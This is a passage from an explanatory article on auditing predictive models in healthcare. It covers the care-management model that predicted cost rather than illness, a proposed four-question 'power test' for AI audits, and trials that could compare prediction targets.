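Obvious ways of choosing the additional data did not work reliably. Tan and colleagues found that a group's gain in accuracy was not significantly linked to its share of the new data or to how closely the new patients resembled the hospital's own. Adding more of the group's members did not reliably help either. But accuracy tended to improve when the new data brought the group's average prediction closer to its true average outcome. A developer can check this only with outcomes for members of the group at the hospital that will use the model.

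### Who chooses the objective

Some critics want audits to examine how an institution came to use a model and chose what it predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the care-management model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution's political choice becomes a technical target, passes an audit against that target, and gains authority from the result. Their proposed test, published in August 2026, has four questions:

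- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and why does the chosen target represent the social goal?
- Who controls the data, the model and the computing infrastructure, and can the institution change supplier or stop using the system?
- Who benefits, and who bears the errors and the work of appealing against them?
- Who can challenge a decision, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy?

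Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing assessments. In its framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already asks organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether to go ahead with it. The EU's rights assessment covers risks and redress, but only encourages the participation of affected groups "where appropriate".

It is doubtful that the first question would have been enough to expose the care-management score. The target was no secret. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and the developer could have given a plausible reason for the choice: the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. Ragnedda and Ruiu's demand that contracts for public systems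 guarantee independent testing is therefore at least as important as an explanation of the target. (They also present 46.5 per cent as the Black share that a better target would have produced, but that figure comes from the simulation that swapped patients. The model trained on chronic conditions selected 26.7 per cent.)

Evidence can settle part of the dispute over what the model should predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and both cost and illness stand in for that benefit. A trial could offer places in the programme at random to some patients with high predicted costs and some with many predicted conditions, then measure how much it improved health and reduced spending in each group.

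If such a trial found that one target saved more money and the other prevented more illness, the hospital would have to decide which it cared about more. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence that decision before an institution uses the system. They also argue that even a statistically balanced system can serve a punitive welfare policy or a form of surveillance that nobody should have automated. Measuring error could not answer that objection. Their claim about bias laundering is easier to test, though they offer no measurements of it. Researchers could give people the same description of a system, tell half of them that it had passed an accuracy audit, and compare how willingly each half accepted the system's purpose.
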